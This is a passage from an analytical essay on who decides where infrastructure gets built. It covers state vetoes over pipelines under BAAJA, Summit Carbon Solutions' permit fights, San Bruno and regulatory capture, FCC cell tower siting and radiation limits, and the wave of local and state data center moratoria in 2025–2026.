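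States keep their veto, but they need "clear and convincing evidence" to refuse a project or demand stronger protections, and they must choose the conditions that burden the developer least. The maximum review for interstate gas pipelines falls from a year to nine months. These details come from *BAAJA is Sacrificing Clean Water for a Gamble* (2026) by Clean Water Action, an environmental group that fought the bill. An earlier House bill would have ended state certification for interstate gas pipelines altogether, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bill Expediting Interstate Gas Pipeline Permitting Passes House* (2025).

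The new standard of proof may matter more than the deadline. In 2016 New York could refuse the Constitution Pipeline because the company's data had gaps. If a state has to prove harm, gaps like these may count against the state instead. NRC staff put themselves in much the same position at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, when they wanted proof of a violation that only a shutdown could provide.

Lawyers disagree about how much will change. The law firm Arnold & Porter called the new hurdles for states "by no means insurmountable" and pointed out that states can still enforce their own water quality standards. C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supported the bill, commissioned and published the firm's memo.

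BAAJA also bars federal agencies from changing or revoking certain existing permits in ways that would prevent a project's construction or normal operation. Seventeen state attorneys general warned that this could lock future administrations into unlawful approvals. Arnold & Porter thinks the danger is smaller, because the law exempts court orders and actions that agencies take under other laws. But in some cases companies can also sue the government for damages over a refusal or an interruption, so an official who wants to stop a risky project now has to consider what the government might owe.

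The Environmental Protection Agency added its own limits the day before the signing. Under its final rule, a state may no longer ask a company to withdraw and resubmit an application, according to EPA (2026). A state also cannot change a certification after issuing it unless the developer agrees, even if it discovers that its conditions were too weak.

### Summit Carbon Solutions

Carbon dioxide pipelines need state permits because there is no federal certificate for them. Summit Carbon Solutions, an Iowa company, wants to collect carbon dioxide from ethanol plants in five states and bury it in North Dakota, which would take about 2,500 miles of pipe. A federal tax credit pays up to $85 for each ton buried, so at the planned capacity of 18 million tons a year, Summit and its partners could collect about $1.5 billion annually.

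| State | What officials decided |
|---|---|
| North Dakota | Refused the route in August 2023 and approved a revised one in November 2024 |
| South Dakota | Refused in September 2023 and again in April 2025 |
| Iowa | Approved the main route in June 2024, but barred construction until both Dakotas approved |
| Minnesota | Approved a 28-mile section in December 2024 |
| Nebraska | Has no state siting permit for these lines, so counties decide |

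South Dakota's commission rejected Summit's first application because the route broke county rules on how far a pipeline must be from homes. The legislature then passed a law letting the state override such rules, but voters repealed it in November 2024. In March 2025 the state banned the use of eminent domain for carbon dioxide pipelines, so Summit would have to go around any landowner who refused. The next month the commission voted 2 to 1 to reject the second application because Summit could no longer show that it could build the line.

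The ban was about property, and many of the farmers who fought for it objected to a private company taking land for a project that mainly earned tax credits. Like California's ban on new reactors, it would stop a project whether or not it was safe.

North Dakota's first refusal did more to improve the project. The state's commission said that Summit had not dealt properly with landowners' objections or with stretches of unstable ground, and the company then proposed a route farther from Bismarck. Unstable ground can break a pipe. In February 2020, a landslide ruptured a carbon dioxide pipeline near Satartia, Mississippi. The gas, which is heavier than air, spread into the village and displaced enough oxygen to stall car engines. About 200 people had to evacuate and 45 went to the hospital, though nobody died.

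Summit has since tried to get around South Dakota. In 2025 it asked Iowa's regulator to loosen the condition about the Dakotas, which would let it look for storage elsewhere. It also wants permits for more branches in Iowa. In September 2026 the regulator proposed hearings on some of these permits for early 2027, though the project's supporters wanted them before the end of the year (Times Republican, *Iowa Utilities Commission to decide on hearing dates for Summit pipeline changes*, 2026). In October the regulator refused to combine the remaining cases (Times Republican, *Summit pushes for utilities commission action on outstanding pipeline dockets*, 2026). The pipeline's legal status is unresolved, and *What's Next for Summit's Carbon 'Pipeline to Nowhere'?* (Beamer, 2026) reports that the company is pressing Iowa to move faster.

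With a FERC certificate, Summit would probably be building by now. The state system also stopped a rival, Navigator, which canceled a 1,300-mile carbon dioxide line in 2023 after South Dakota refused it a permit. But separate state permits do not always slow a pipeline this much. Between 2014 and 2016, the Dakota Access oil pipeline won approval from all four states on its route, including South Dakota and Iowa. Its serious trouble came from a federal permit to cross under a Missouri River reservoir near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. Much of the difference between Summit and Dakota Access was political, since farmers who had lost land to Dakota Access were better organized when Summit arrived.

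### Why a route is not like a site

Jurisdiction shopping is much harder for a pipeline than for a data center. Summit needed permits from every state between the ethanol plants and the storage wells. Suppose each of five states approves 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the same invented rates as before. Then 59% of good projects and only 0.2% of bad ones would win approval in all five.

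Companies can reapply, as Summit did in both Dakotas. If every state gives an independent second hearing, the pass rates rise to 95% for good projects and 3.5% for bad ones. That is a very good screen, much better than FERC's seems to be. But the states refused carbon dioxide lines mostly over land and county rules, so the real states were probably much worse than this at telling bad projects from good ones.

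When a county refuses a data center, the hazard often moves next door, but South Dakota's refusal of Summit's pipeline did not simply move the hazard, because there was no easy way around the state. The refusal also deprived ethanol plants in Iowa of a project that Iowa had approved, and Iowans had no vote on it. This is the best argument for a federal certificate. Without one, a single state can hold up a line that every other state wants, or demand major concessions for letting it through.

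A county that turns away a data center does not stop its neighbors from building their own, so the main reason for FERC's power over gas routes does not apply to data centers. Anyone who cites gas pipelines as a precedent for overriding local data center bans needs another reason, such as a national shortage of computing capacity. The success of state vetoes against pipelines is also weak evidence that county vetoes could stop a dangerous data center, since a developer could build it in another county.

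A developer can sometimes avoid state permitting by converting an existing pipeline. Tallgrass, another pipeline company, converted a gas line of about 400 miles through Nebraska to carry carbon dioxide to Wyoming, and it needed far fewer new permits than Summit.

### Who may think about safety

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets the safety standards for interstate pipelines, including how thick the steel must be, how a company tests it and how often it inspects. Federal law forbids states to add their own safety standards. The same law bars PHMSA from deciding where a pipeline goes, and states choose the routes for carbon dioxide lines.

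In July 2026, a lawyer for North Dakota's Public Service Commission argued in court that the commission can't consider public safety when choosing a pipeline's route (North Dakota Monitor's *Safety not a factor in determining North Dakota pipeline routes, attorney says* (2026)). But a pipeline's distance from a village is one of the main things that determine how many people a rupture would hurt.

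Counties have tried to fill the gap with minimum distances. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the rules of two Iowa counties because they were in effect safety standards. In October 2026 a state judge in North Dakota ruled that the state's siting rules do not automatically override local zoning, according to the North Dakota Monitor's *Summit pipeline ruling in North Dakota called a win for local control* (2026). That may revive some county limits on Summit's route, but the same federal appeals court covers North Dakota. A county there would do well to justify its limits by farmland and property values and not mention ruptures, much as California's legislators cited the cost of reactors.

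After Satartia, PHMSA found that the pipeline's owner had badly underestimated how far the gas could spread and had not warned local emergency crews. It released tougher draft rules for carbon dioxide pipelines in January 2025, days before Trump took office, and the new administration withdrew them. States could not adopt the rules for interstate pipelines themselves, so the withdrawal left those pipelines without the tougher rules nationwide.

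PHMSA can order a company to shut down a dangerous line, and it has done so many times after spills. It can also use its authority to let a line restart. An oil pipeline near Santa Barbara, California, closed in 2015 after it burst and spilled more than 100,000 gallons. A new owner needed the state fire marshal's approval to restart it. In December 2025 PHMSA declared that the line was interstate, which took the decision away from the fire marshal. PHMSA then approved the restart plan itself, and California sued.

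Courts have also been reluctant to shut down operating pipelines. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the Dakota Access oil pipeline to shut down because the government had approved its river crossing without an adequate environmental review. An appeals court agreed that the review was inadequate but blocked the shutdown.

### San Bruno

Federal standards set a minimum for pipelines that stay inside one state. A state can take over the inspections and set stricter rules. California had done this for decades when, on September 9, 2010, a 30-inch gas line belonging to Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E took 95 minutes to shut off the gas.

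The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reported in 2011 that PG&E had laid the section in 1956 using short pieces of pipe, some with seams welded only partway through. The company's records described the section as seamless. A high-pressure water test would probably have exposed the flaw, but California exempted existing lines when it began requiring these tests for new ones in 1961, and federal regulators did the same in 1970. The investigators mainly blamed PG&E, but they listed both exemptions as contributing causes, along with the California Public Utilities Commission's failure to notice that PG&E's inspection program was poor. They also found that PHMSA had done little to check the state's work.

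California had the power to be stricter than the federal government but did not use it. Evidence of why came out later, largely because of the city of San Bruno, which had no authority over the pipeline. The city sued the state commission for its correspondence with PG&E and published thousands of pages of it in 2014. PG&E then disclosed emails in which its executives had lobbied commission officials over which judge would hear a $1.3 billion rate case. One commissioner and the chief of staff to Michael Peevey, the commission's president, had tried to help. PG&E fired three executives, and Peevey, who had once been president of another large California utility, left when his term ended that December.

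This is clear evidence of regulatory capture at the state level, but it doesn't show that capture caused the explosion. The emails were mostly about rates and the choice of judge, the bad welds were 54 years old, and federal regulators had made the same exemption, though no one has shown that they were as close to PG&E. The closeness probably made it harder for the commission's inspectors to be tough on a company that their superiors were helping.

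The state commission eventually imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E in 2015, and in 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of violating pipeline safety law and obstructing the accident investigation. California also corrected the underlying rule before the federal government did. In June 2011, nine months after the explosion, the commission ordered the state's gas companies to test or replace every transmission line that had never had a proper pressure test. PHMSA adopted a narrower version for the rest of the country in 2019 and gave companies until 2035 to finish. Other states could copy California's rule for lines within their borders, but none could order the tests on an interstate line.

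## Cell towers: local permits under a federal safety standard

Congress split authority over cell towers much as it did over pipelines. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left siting to local governments and radiation limits to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

### The 1996 compromise

Phone companies needed thousands of new towers in the mid-1990s, and many towns were refusing or stalling them. The House of Representatives wanted the FCC to write national rules on where towers could go. Congress settled instead on Section 332(c)(7) of the Communications Act, which preserves local authority over siting but limits how towns may use it.

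According to the FCC's summary of the section, a town may not discriminate unreasonably between companies that offer equivalent services, or prohibit wireless service, openly or in effect. It must act on applications within a reasonable time, and it must put any refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence in a written record. It may not base its decision, directly or indirectly, on the effects of radio emissions if the antenna meets the FCC's limits. A company that thinks a town has broken these rules has 30 days to sue.

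The act requires a town to give written reasons when it refuses a tower, but not when it approves one. In 2010 the city council of Roswell, Georgia, refused a 108-foot T-Mobile tower. Council members explained their votes at the meeting, but the city's letter two days later gave no reasons, and the city didn't publish the minutes until weeks afterward. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a city must give its reasons in writing at about the same time as its refusal, so that the company can decide whether to sue.

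Congress wrote this bar into the statute, while courts had to infer a similar one on state nuclear safety rules. The two bars affect local politics in much the same way. Residents who come to a cell tower hearing because they fear the antenna have to talk about the view or property values instead. A group in Santa Fe, New Mexico, challenged the cell tower bar as unconstitutional. The Department of Justice defended it in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2022), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

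If a town refuses a cell tower, the company can't build it far away, because an antenna serves only the area around it. The town bears most of the resulting bad reception and keeps its view, so it has some reason to weigh the two sensibly. Travelers and people calling an ambulance also lose, and they have no vote in the town, but the harm to outsiders is much smaller than when one state blocks a pipeline that five states need.

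### Shot clocks

The 1996 act didn't say how long a "reasonable" time was. In 2008 CTIA, the wireless industry's lobby, told the FCC that about 3,300 applications were waiting for local decisions. More than 760 had waited over a year and about 180 over three years. This was the industry's own count, but the problem was real, since a town could block a tower by never deciding on the application.

The FCC responded in 2009 with deadlines known as shot clocks. According to the FCC's *Build America* (2025), a notice proposing further changes to siting rules, a town had 90 days to decide on adding equipment to an existing structure and 150 days to decide on anything else. Arlington, Texas, argued that the FCC had no authority to interpret this part of the law, but the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC in 2013.

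Congress went further in 2012. A local government now "may not deny, and shall approve" changes to an existing tower that don't substantially alter its size, and the FCC gives it 60 days to do so. A town's real veto comes when someone proposes a new tower, because the town can't refuse later equipment that stays within that limit.

### The small-cell order

Fifth-generation (5G) phone service uses some higher frequencies that don't carry as far, so companies needed many more antennas, often on streetlights and utility poles. In September 2018 the FCC adopted an order for these "small cells", which it defined mainly as antennas of up to three cubic feet on structures no taller than 50 feet. Towns got 60 days to decide on an application to use an existing structure and 90 days for a new one. The order also limited fees to a town's reasonable costs. The FCC presumed that $500 for an application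 covering up to five small cells, plus $270 a year for each, would be acceptable. A separate 2018 order barred moratoria on telecommunications construction, including unofficial ones that result from delay.

The FCC reasoned that companies have limited budgets, so a high fee in one city leaves less money for antennas elsewhere. Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel dissented in part, pointing out that no carrier had promised to spend more in rural areas because of the order (Telecompetitor, 2018).

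Dozens of cities sued. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court upheld the deadlines, the fee limits and the ban on moratoria. One of the three judges disagreed about the fees, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC's One-Touch Make-Ready Pole Attachment Rules Upheld* (2020). The cities won back some control over appearance. The FCC had barred towns from making their aesthetic rules for small cells more burdensome than their rules for other infrastructure. The court struck down this limit because the statute forbids only unreasonable discrimination between companies offering equivalent services.

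A company still has to sue when a town misses a deadline, and judges have differed on the remedy. In 2022 a judge ordered Colonie, New York, to issue AT&T's permits immediately. In 2023 another judge found that Berkeley, California, had missed its deadline with Verizon but put off deciding the remedy. Cambridge, Massachusetts, rejected an application as incomplete on the last day allowed, and a judge found no violation.

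### What faster siting achieved

Brendan Carr, who led the FCC's small-cell work and now chairs the agency, said the 2018 reforms "worked" (FCC, 2025). The FCC cites CTIA figures showing that the number of small cells grew 110% after 2018, while the total number of working cell sites grew 24%. But carriers began launching 5G within months of the reforms and would have needed many more small cells anyway. By April 2019, 22 states had also passed laws to speed up small-cell deployment. These figures therefore can't show how much of the growth the FCC caused.

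The evidence on delay is a bit better. If the industry's 2008 count was right, nearly a quarter of pending applications had waited more than a year. A company can now take a town to court after five months at most, unless the application was incomplete. Towns also charged a lot to review full-size towers, which the 2018 fee limits didn't cover. Thurston County, Washington, for example, has a base application fee of $25,776.

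The case for centralizing is strongest for the radiation limit. Phones and antennas are made for a national market, and a different limit in every county would inconvenience manufacturers and make it easy to block a network. The Brussels regional government, for example, sets its own limit on antennas, which for years was far stricter than the international guideline. Proximus, a Belgian phone company, began offering 5G elsewhere in the country in 2020, but Brussels got wide coverage only after the region loosened its limit in 2023.

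### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the FCC asked whether to extend the small-cell fee limits to full-size towers and whether to create a fast process for settling disputes. It also asked whether state AI laws might obstruct wireless service. The most important question was whether an application should count as approved if a town misses its deadline. The FCC had considered this rule in 2018 but decided that the new deadlines would be enough without it.

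Under automatic approval, a town's failure to respond in time would approve a tower instead of holding it up. If a small planning office receives 40 applications at once and has time to read 25, the other 15 would be approved unread, whether good or bad. This matters less for cell towers than it would for a reactor, since the usual result of a bad siting decision is an ugly tower. Virginia already has a similar rule, and a federal appeals court held in August 2025 that a locality there loses the power to decide if it misses its deadline.

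The proposal drew more than 3,000 comments, many from local governments that said it would strain their planning departments and reduce public input, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC’s ‘Build America’ proposal draws widespread opposition as comments top 3,000*. The FCC's August 2026 agenda listed November 2 as the target date for final rules, subject to revision (Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules* (2026)).

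A new FCC order may be harder to defend in court than the 2018 one. When Arlington and Portland lost, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, and in 2025 it ruled that trial judges need not follow the FCC's interpretations in private lawsuits.

The FCC is also extending the approach to wired networks. In June 2026 it proposed cost-based fees and a 120-day deadline for local permits, according to the consulting firm JSI. One supporter, in reactions the FCC collected, warned against letting red tape become a "backdoor veto".

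The FCC has finished only one change, a September 30, 2026 vote to cut back its own environmental reviews of wireless construction (Neenan (2026), in *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments*). From December 17, about 13,262 full-size sites a year will no longer need a review, which the FCC expects to save about $31.5 million a year, according to Gayed (2026), in *The FCC Just Erased Environmental Review for Most New Cell Sites*. That is roughly $2,400 a site, a small share of what a tower costs.

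### Radiation limits from 1996

Unlike X-rays, radio waves carry too little energy to strip electrons from atoms, but strong ones can heat the body. The FCC designed its limits to prevent this heating. Researchers had found that animals changed their behavior when they absorbed about 4 watts per kilogram of body weight. The FCC set the whole-body limit for the public at one-fiftieth of that, or 0.08 watts per kilogram. It took these numbers from engineering and radiation-protection organizations. According to the FCC, people at ground level near a typical tower receive thousands of times less than the limit.

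The FCC last updated the limits in 1996. Critics say that weaker exposure can do harm without heating. Federal appeals courts rejected lawsuits in 2000 and 2004 that tried to make the FCC act on such claims. In 2012 GAO, the congressional auditor, urged the FCC to reassess its limits for mobile phones. The next year the FCC opened an inquiry into whether the limits were still adequate, and it closed the inquiry in December 2019 without changing them.

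Several groups sued, and in August 2021 they won in part. In the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission*, two of three judges held that the FCC had given no real reason for dismissing evidence of harms other than cancer, such as effects on memory and fertility. The FCC had relied on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which said that the evidence as a whole showed no harm but didn't explain how it had weighed the studies. The FCC had also noted that no health agency had asked for stricter limits, but the judges answered that an agency's silence doesn't show whether it looked at the evidence. The FCC had also ignored a letter from the Department of the Interior about the effect of towers on migratory birds.

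This is a small example of reviewers sharing a mistake. Two federal agencies seemed to have judged the evidence, but the second had only repeated the first, so outsiders could not check either agency's reasoning.

The court rejected the claims about cancer because the FCC had adequately explained its position on them. It took no side in the scientific debate and left the limits in force. The explanation it required of the FCC was modest. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in part, explained why some of the studies didn't matter. The majority said that such an explanation from the FCC would probably have been enough, if those studies were representative.

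By September 2025, four years later, the FCC had still not published the explanation. By then Robert F. Kennedy Jr., one of the lawyers who had sued the FCC, was the US health secretary and oversaw the FDA. In January 2026 his department announced a study of cellphone radiation, and the FDA took down web pages with its earlier conclusions. A new review could be useful, but many people will doubt its findings, whatever they are, because Kennedy has long promoted claims about vaccines that scientists reject.

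### What health bodies conclude

Most health bodies think exposure below the limits has no established harmful effects. The FDA said in 2018 that the total evidence did not support such effects in humans. The international commission that most countries follow revised its guidelines in 2020 and kept its whole-body limit for the public, which is the same as the FCC's.

The evidence on cancer is more mixed, but it mostly points the same way. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic", a category it uses when evidence is limited. In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program reported heart tumors in male rats exposed for nine hours a day over two years. Even the lowest dose was nearly 20 times the whole-body limit for the public. A 2024 review of human studies for the WHO found, with moderate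 certainty, that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer. Good evidence is scarcer on children and on very long exposure, two of the subjects the court told the FCC to address.

The 1996 limits may well be right, in which case the FCC's slowness has done little harm so far. But outsiders would see the same delay if the limits were wrong. The FCC took six years to finish an inquiry, a court found that inquiry inadequate almost two years later, and at least four more years have passed without an answer.

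Minnesota's stricter reactor limits at least forced the Atomic Energy Commission to defend its own limits in public. Section 332(c)(7) prevents towns and states from setting stricter limits for antennas. In 2020 a New Hampshire state commission recommended keeping new antennas away from homes and schools to reduce exposure, but a law based on this advice would have put the state at risk of a lawsuit.

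### Whether the industry has captured the FCC

The journalist Norm Alster argued in *Captured Agency* (2015), published by an ethics center at Harvard, that the communications industry controls the FCC. Much of his evidence is about people who move between the two. Tom Wheeler ran CTIA before he chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017. Meredith Attwell Baker voted as a commissioner to let Comcast buy NBCUniversal, left for a job at Comcast a few months later, and went on to run CTIA. Ajit Pai, who chaired the FCC when it adopted the small-cell order and closed the radiation inquiry, also became CTIA's head in 2025.

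Defenders reply that people who understand phone networks mostly learn about them by working on them. In 2015 Wheeler also pushed through net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, over fierce objections from the industry that had once employed him. In 2024 the FCC fined the largest wireless carriers nearly $200 million for sharing customers' locations without consent, and the companies fought the fines in court.

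The job moves are good evidence that the FCC's leaders and the industry share an outlook, but weak evidence that regulatory capture explains the radiation limits. Expert bodies abroad arrived at similar limits, and other US agencies weren't pushing for stricter ones. Congress also told the FCC in 1996 to speed up the spread of new technology, so the agency would probably favor towers even if nobody changed jobs. The FCC still both promotes wireless networks and sets their safety limits, and it has few staff with the medical training to object. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up.

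### Checking antennas that are already running

The FCC mostly relies on companies to determine whether an antenna will exceed the limits. In 2014 The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers who had audited more than 5,000 sites found that about one in ten broke the rules. The danger was mainly to roofers and other workers who got close to rooftop antennas, not to people on the street. That year Verizon paid $50,000 to settle an FCC investigation of rooftop sites in Philadelphia and Hartford.

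Some towns do their own checks that antennas meet the federal limit, without setting a stricter one. Chino Hills, California, requires every applicant to show that its site complies, according to the City of Chino Hills' *Can the City regulate radio frequency emission levels from wireless antennas?*. Fountain Hills, Arizona, can hire an engineer to test an antenna without warning and bill the company, though for no more than one test a year unless the antenna fails.

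In its 2025 notice, the FCC asked whether to restrict such tests, objecting that some towns make companies pay for them without reason to suspect a problem. It also asked about local rules that keep antennas a set distance from homes, such as a 300-foot proposal in San Mateo, California. Under the 1996 act, the FCC has a good argument against distance rules based on fear of radiation. Its argument against testing is weaker, because the act protects only antennas that meet the limits, and someone has to check whether they do. The FCC could cap the price of a test and still let towns order one.

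Towns may also lose a way to reconsider old towers. Some issue permits that expire, and when a company applies to renew one, the town can demand changes. Ventura County, California, for example, requires companies renewing a permit to install less visible equipment where feasible. The FCC asked whether to ban expiration dates, or to allow new conditions at renewal only for legitimate safety reasons. Since towns cannot consider radiation below the federal limits, the second option would leave them with matters such as the risk of a tower collapsing.

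## Data centers refused by towns and states

Congress has set no rules for how a town must handle a data center application, though it does require deadlines and written reasons for cell towers. A local government's power to refuse a data center therefore comes almost entirely from its state. Few local governments used that power before 2024, but so many now do that it is hard to keep count.

### Moratoria

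Bommarito collected about 4,400 documents and found at least 222 local and state moratoria in 30 states by April 2026. They cover data centers, wind and solar farms, and large batteries, and about 207 mention data centers. About 130 date from the first four months of 2026, more than twice as many as from all of 2025. The count includes some moratoria that were only proposed, so fewer were in force.

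Ohio, Michigan and Georgia account for 93 of the 222, mostly because developers had proposed very large projects there. Monroe County, Georgia, acted after nearly 900 people came to a hearing. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

Most of these measures give officials time to write rules, and some last much longer than others. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks because it had already adopted a new zoning district. DeKalb County, Georgia, has extended its original 100 days several times. Each counts as one moratorium, so the total is a poor guide to how much construction they prevent.

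Many pauses on data centers might not survive a lawsuit. In a set of 348 texts, Bommarito found that 59% never define the use they regulate. Without a definition, a pause on "data centers" could apply to a hospital's server room, or let a developer argue that its building is really a warehouse. About 77% contain no exemptions, even for projects that already have permits, and fewer than one in four include the detailed findings that courts expect.

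Judges generally defer to local officials on whether a pause is reasonable, provided the officials use the time to study the issue. In 1976 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a town must act in good faith, limit the length of the pause and proceed promptly with its study. A pause can also fail on procedure, as when a South Carolina court threw out a moratorium on building permits because the council had adopted it by a simple motion.

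Localities in Virginia and Pennsylvania can't impose moratoria. Virginia's Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that state law gave Fairfax County no power to stop accepting development plans. Judging proposals one at a time, as Loudoun County now does, takes more work than a moratorium but probably produces better decisions, since a moratorium stops good and bad projects alike.

### Blocked, delayed and canceled

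Three organizations count the projects that local opposition has stopped, but they use different criteria. Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents have "blocked or delayed". Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news site Heatmap, counts cancellations. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts projects "stopped" by community opposition, which in practice also means cancellations.

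A delayed project may still open, perhaps only a few months late, and a company can build elsewhere after a project is canceled at one site. Adding up quarterly totals of "blocked or delayed" projects may also count the same project twice, if opponents delay it in the spring and block it in the summer.

Data Center Watch counted 48 projects worth $156 billion in all of 2025, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026). The group's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a record. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

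Heatmap counted two data center cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that projects worth at least $260 billion were canceled in the first nine months of 2026, with half of that total coming from July to September. Heatmap's researchers, who survey public officials and review regulatory filings and local news, think the figure is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose a price.

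For the same July to September quarter, Relae counted 16 canceled projects worth $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

| Source of the count | What it counts | Period | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
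| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | Canceled | 2025 | 25 | At least 4.7 gigawatts |
| Heatmap | Canceled | July–September 2026 | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Relae | Canceled | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap's figure for that quarter is about twice Relae's, so all the dollar totals are rough. The three organizations sell data or services related to the conflicts they count, so they have some reason to look for large numbers. But they agree that cancellations have risen sharply since 2024.

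Of Relae's 16 cases, local governments formally denied seven and ended four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. A developer may withdraw because it expects to lose, so counting only votes can understate the effect of local vetoes. In Howell Township, Michigan, officials imposed a six-month moratorium in response to a proposed $1 billion Meta-backed campus, and the developer withdrew its rezoning request.

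### The November 2026 votes

On November 3, 2026, voters around the country decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and took the restrictive side in 40. Bonatesta (2026) classified the results in *Voters favored limiting data center development* for Ballotpedia, an election-tracking website. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. They also defeated 13 measures that favored data centers, including four that would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio.

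The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Voters had also favored limits in all six local measures earlier in the year.

A data center usually gets on the ballot where someone has proposed one and enough neighbors are angry about it, so the towns that voted were not a random sample of American towns. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, but opposition there extends beyond the towns that voted. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

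Some of the measures create new veto points. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power, or uses more than half a million gallons of water a day. A developer can win over a five-member board with a promise of tax revenue much more easily than it can win over a whole town. The disadvantage is that voters can only approve or reject a finished proposal, whereas a board can ask for quieter generators and vote again next month.

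### Statewide pauses

New York was the first state to pause large data centers. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stops certain state permits for up to a year. The order applies to proposed facilities able to draw at least 50 megawatts, unless the state had already accepted their applications as complete (Randolph 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*). The state cited energy demand, water, air quality and noise, according to ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers*.

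During the pause, the state's Department of Public Service is studying the environmental effects of data centers in general. Few towns could afford a study like that, and all of them will be able to use it, but they may also all overlook any effects it leaves out.

Under a statewide pause, developers also can't avoid the restriction by moving to another county, though they can still go to another state, such as Pennsylvania. According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centers, were seeking connections to New York's grid when Hochul signed the order.

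On June 4 the legislature passed its own, broader one-year moratorium, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill starts at 20 megawatts and adds environmental assessments, new electricity and water rates for data centers, and labor protections (New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*). *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill had not yet reached Hochul at the start of December. A governor can withdraw an executive order at any time but would need the legislature to repeal a law.

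Texas, which has courted data centers for years, followed New York within three weeks. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until state agencies had audited every data center that wants to connect to the main grid, according to ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). The order could delay about 300 large projects, though many others fall outside it (KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026)). In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, which Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026) describes as one of several escalating steps before the November election. A data center with its own gas plant may not need the grid, but it does need an air permit, so the extension probably covers projects that the first order missed.

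Maine's legislators approved a statewide moratorium in the spring of 2026, before either of these orders, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She objected that it made no exception for a project that the town of Jay wanted at a closed paper mill. Like preemption of local refusals, a statewide pause takes the decision away from towns, including those that want a data center. Opponents of data centers in Maine then went back to local government, and in November voters in three places in the state approved six-month moratoria.

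### Saline Township and Project Blue

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data center meant for OpenAI. The developer, Related Digital, sued. Michigan law generally forbids a township to exclude a lawful land use entirely if people need it there, and the township had no zoning for data centers. The board settled within weeks. It allowed the data center, and Related Digital promised to limit noise and water use and to pay about $14 million for purposes such as fire services and farmland preservation.

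Construction began weeks after the refusal, according to Fortune, which puts the cost at $16 billion. The local utility has contracted to supply the site with 1,383 megawatts, more than many nuclear reactors produce. The neighboring City of Saline adopted its own moratorium, which does not apply in the township.

A township of a few thousand people can't easily afford a long lawsuit against a company with billions of dollars at stake, so the threat of one can make it negotiate after refusing a data center. A township that refused one might have done better to pause first and write rules allowing data centers on suitable land, because then it could not have been accused of excluding them. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that developers are suing more often and have already won some cases.

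In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data center planned for 290 acres of desert outside the city. Pima County had agreed to sell and rezone the land, but the developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted the city to annex it so that the city could supply water for cooling. The vote followed crowded and angry hearings.

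The council controlled the water but could not veto the building, and Beale kept the site. It switched to a cooling system that uses far less water and arranged to buy power from the local utility, and state regulators approved the power contract that December. Tucson's refusal therefore protected its water, the opponents' main concern. But this kind of cooling generally uses more electricity, and the city lost the chance to attach conditions to the project.

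### Whether refused projects move

Cancellation counts don't show how often companies respond to a refusal by moving the project to a more willing jurisdiction. If a company cancels a campus in one county and builds it in the next, Heatmap and Relae still record a cancellation. The project that left Memphis for Mississippi is the clearest example of such a move.

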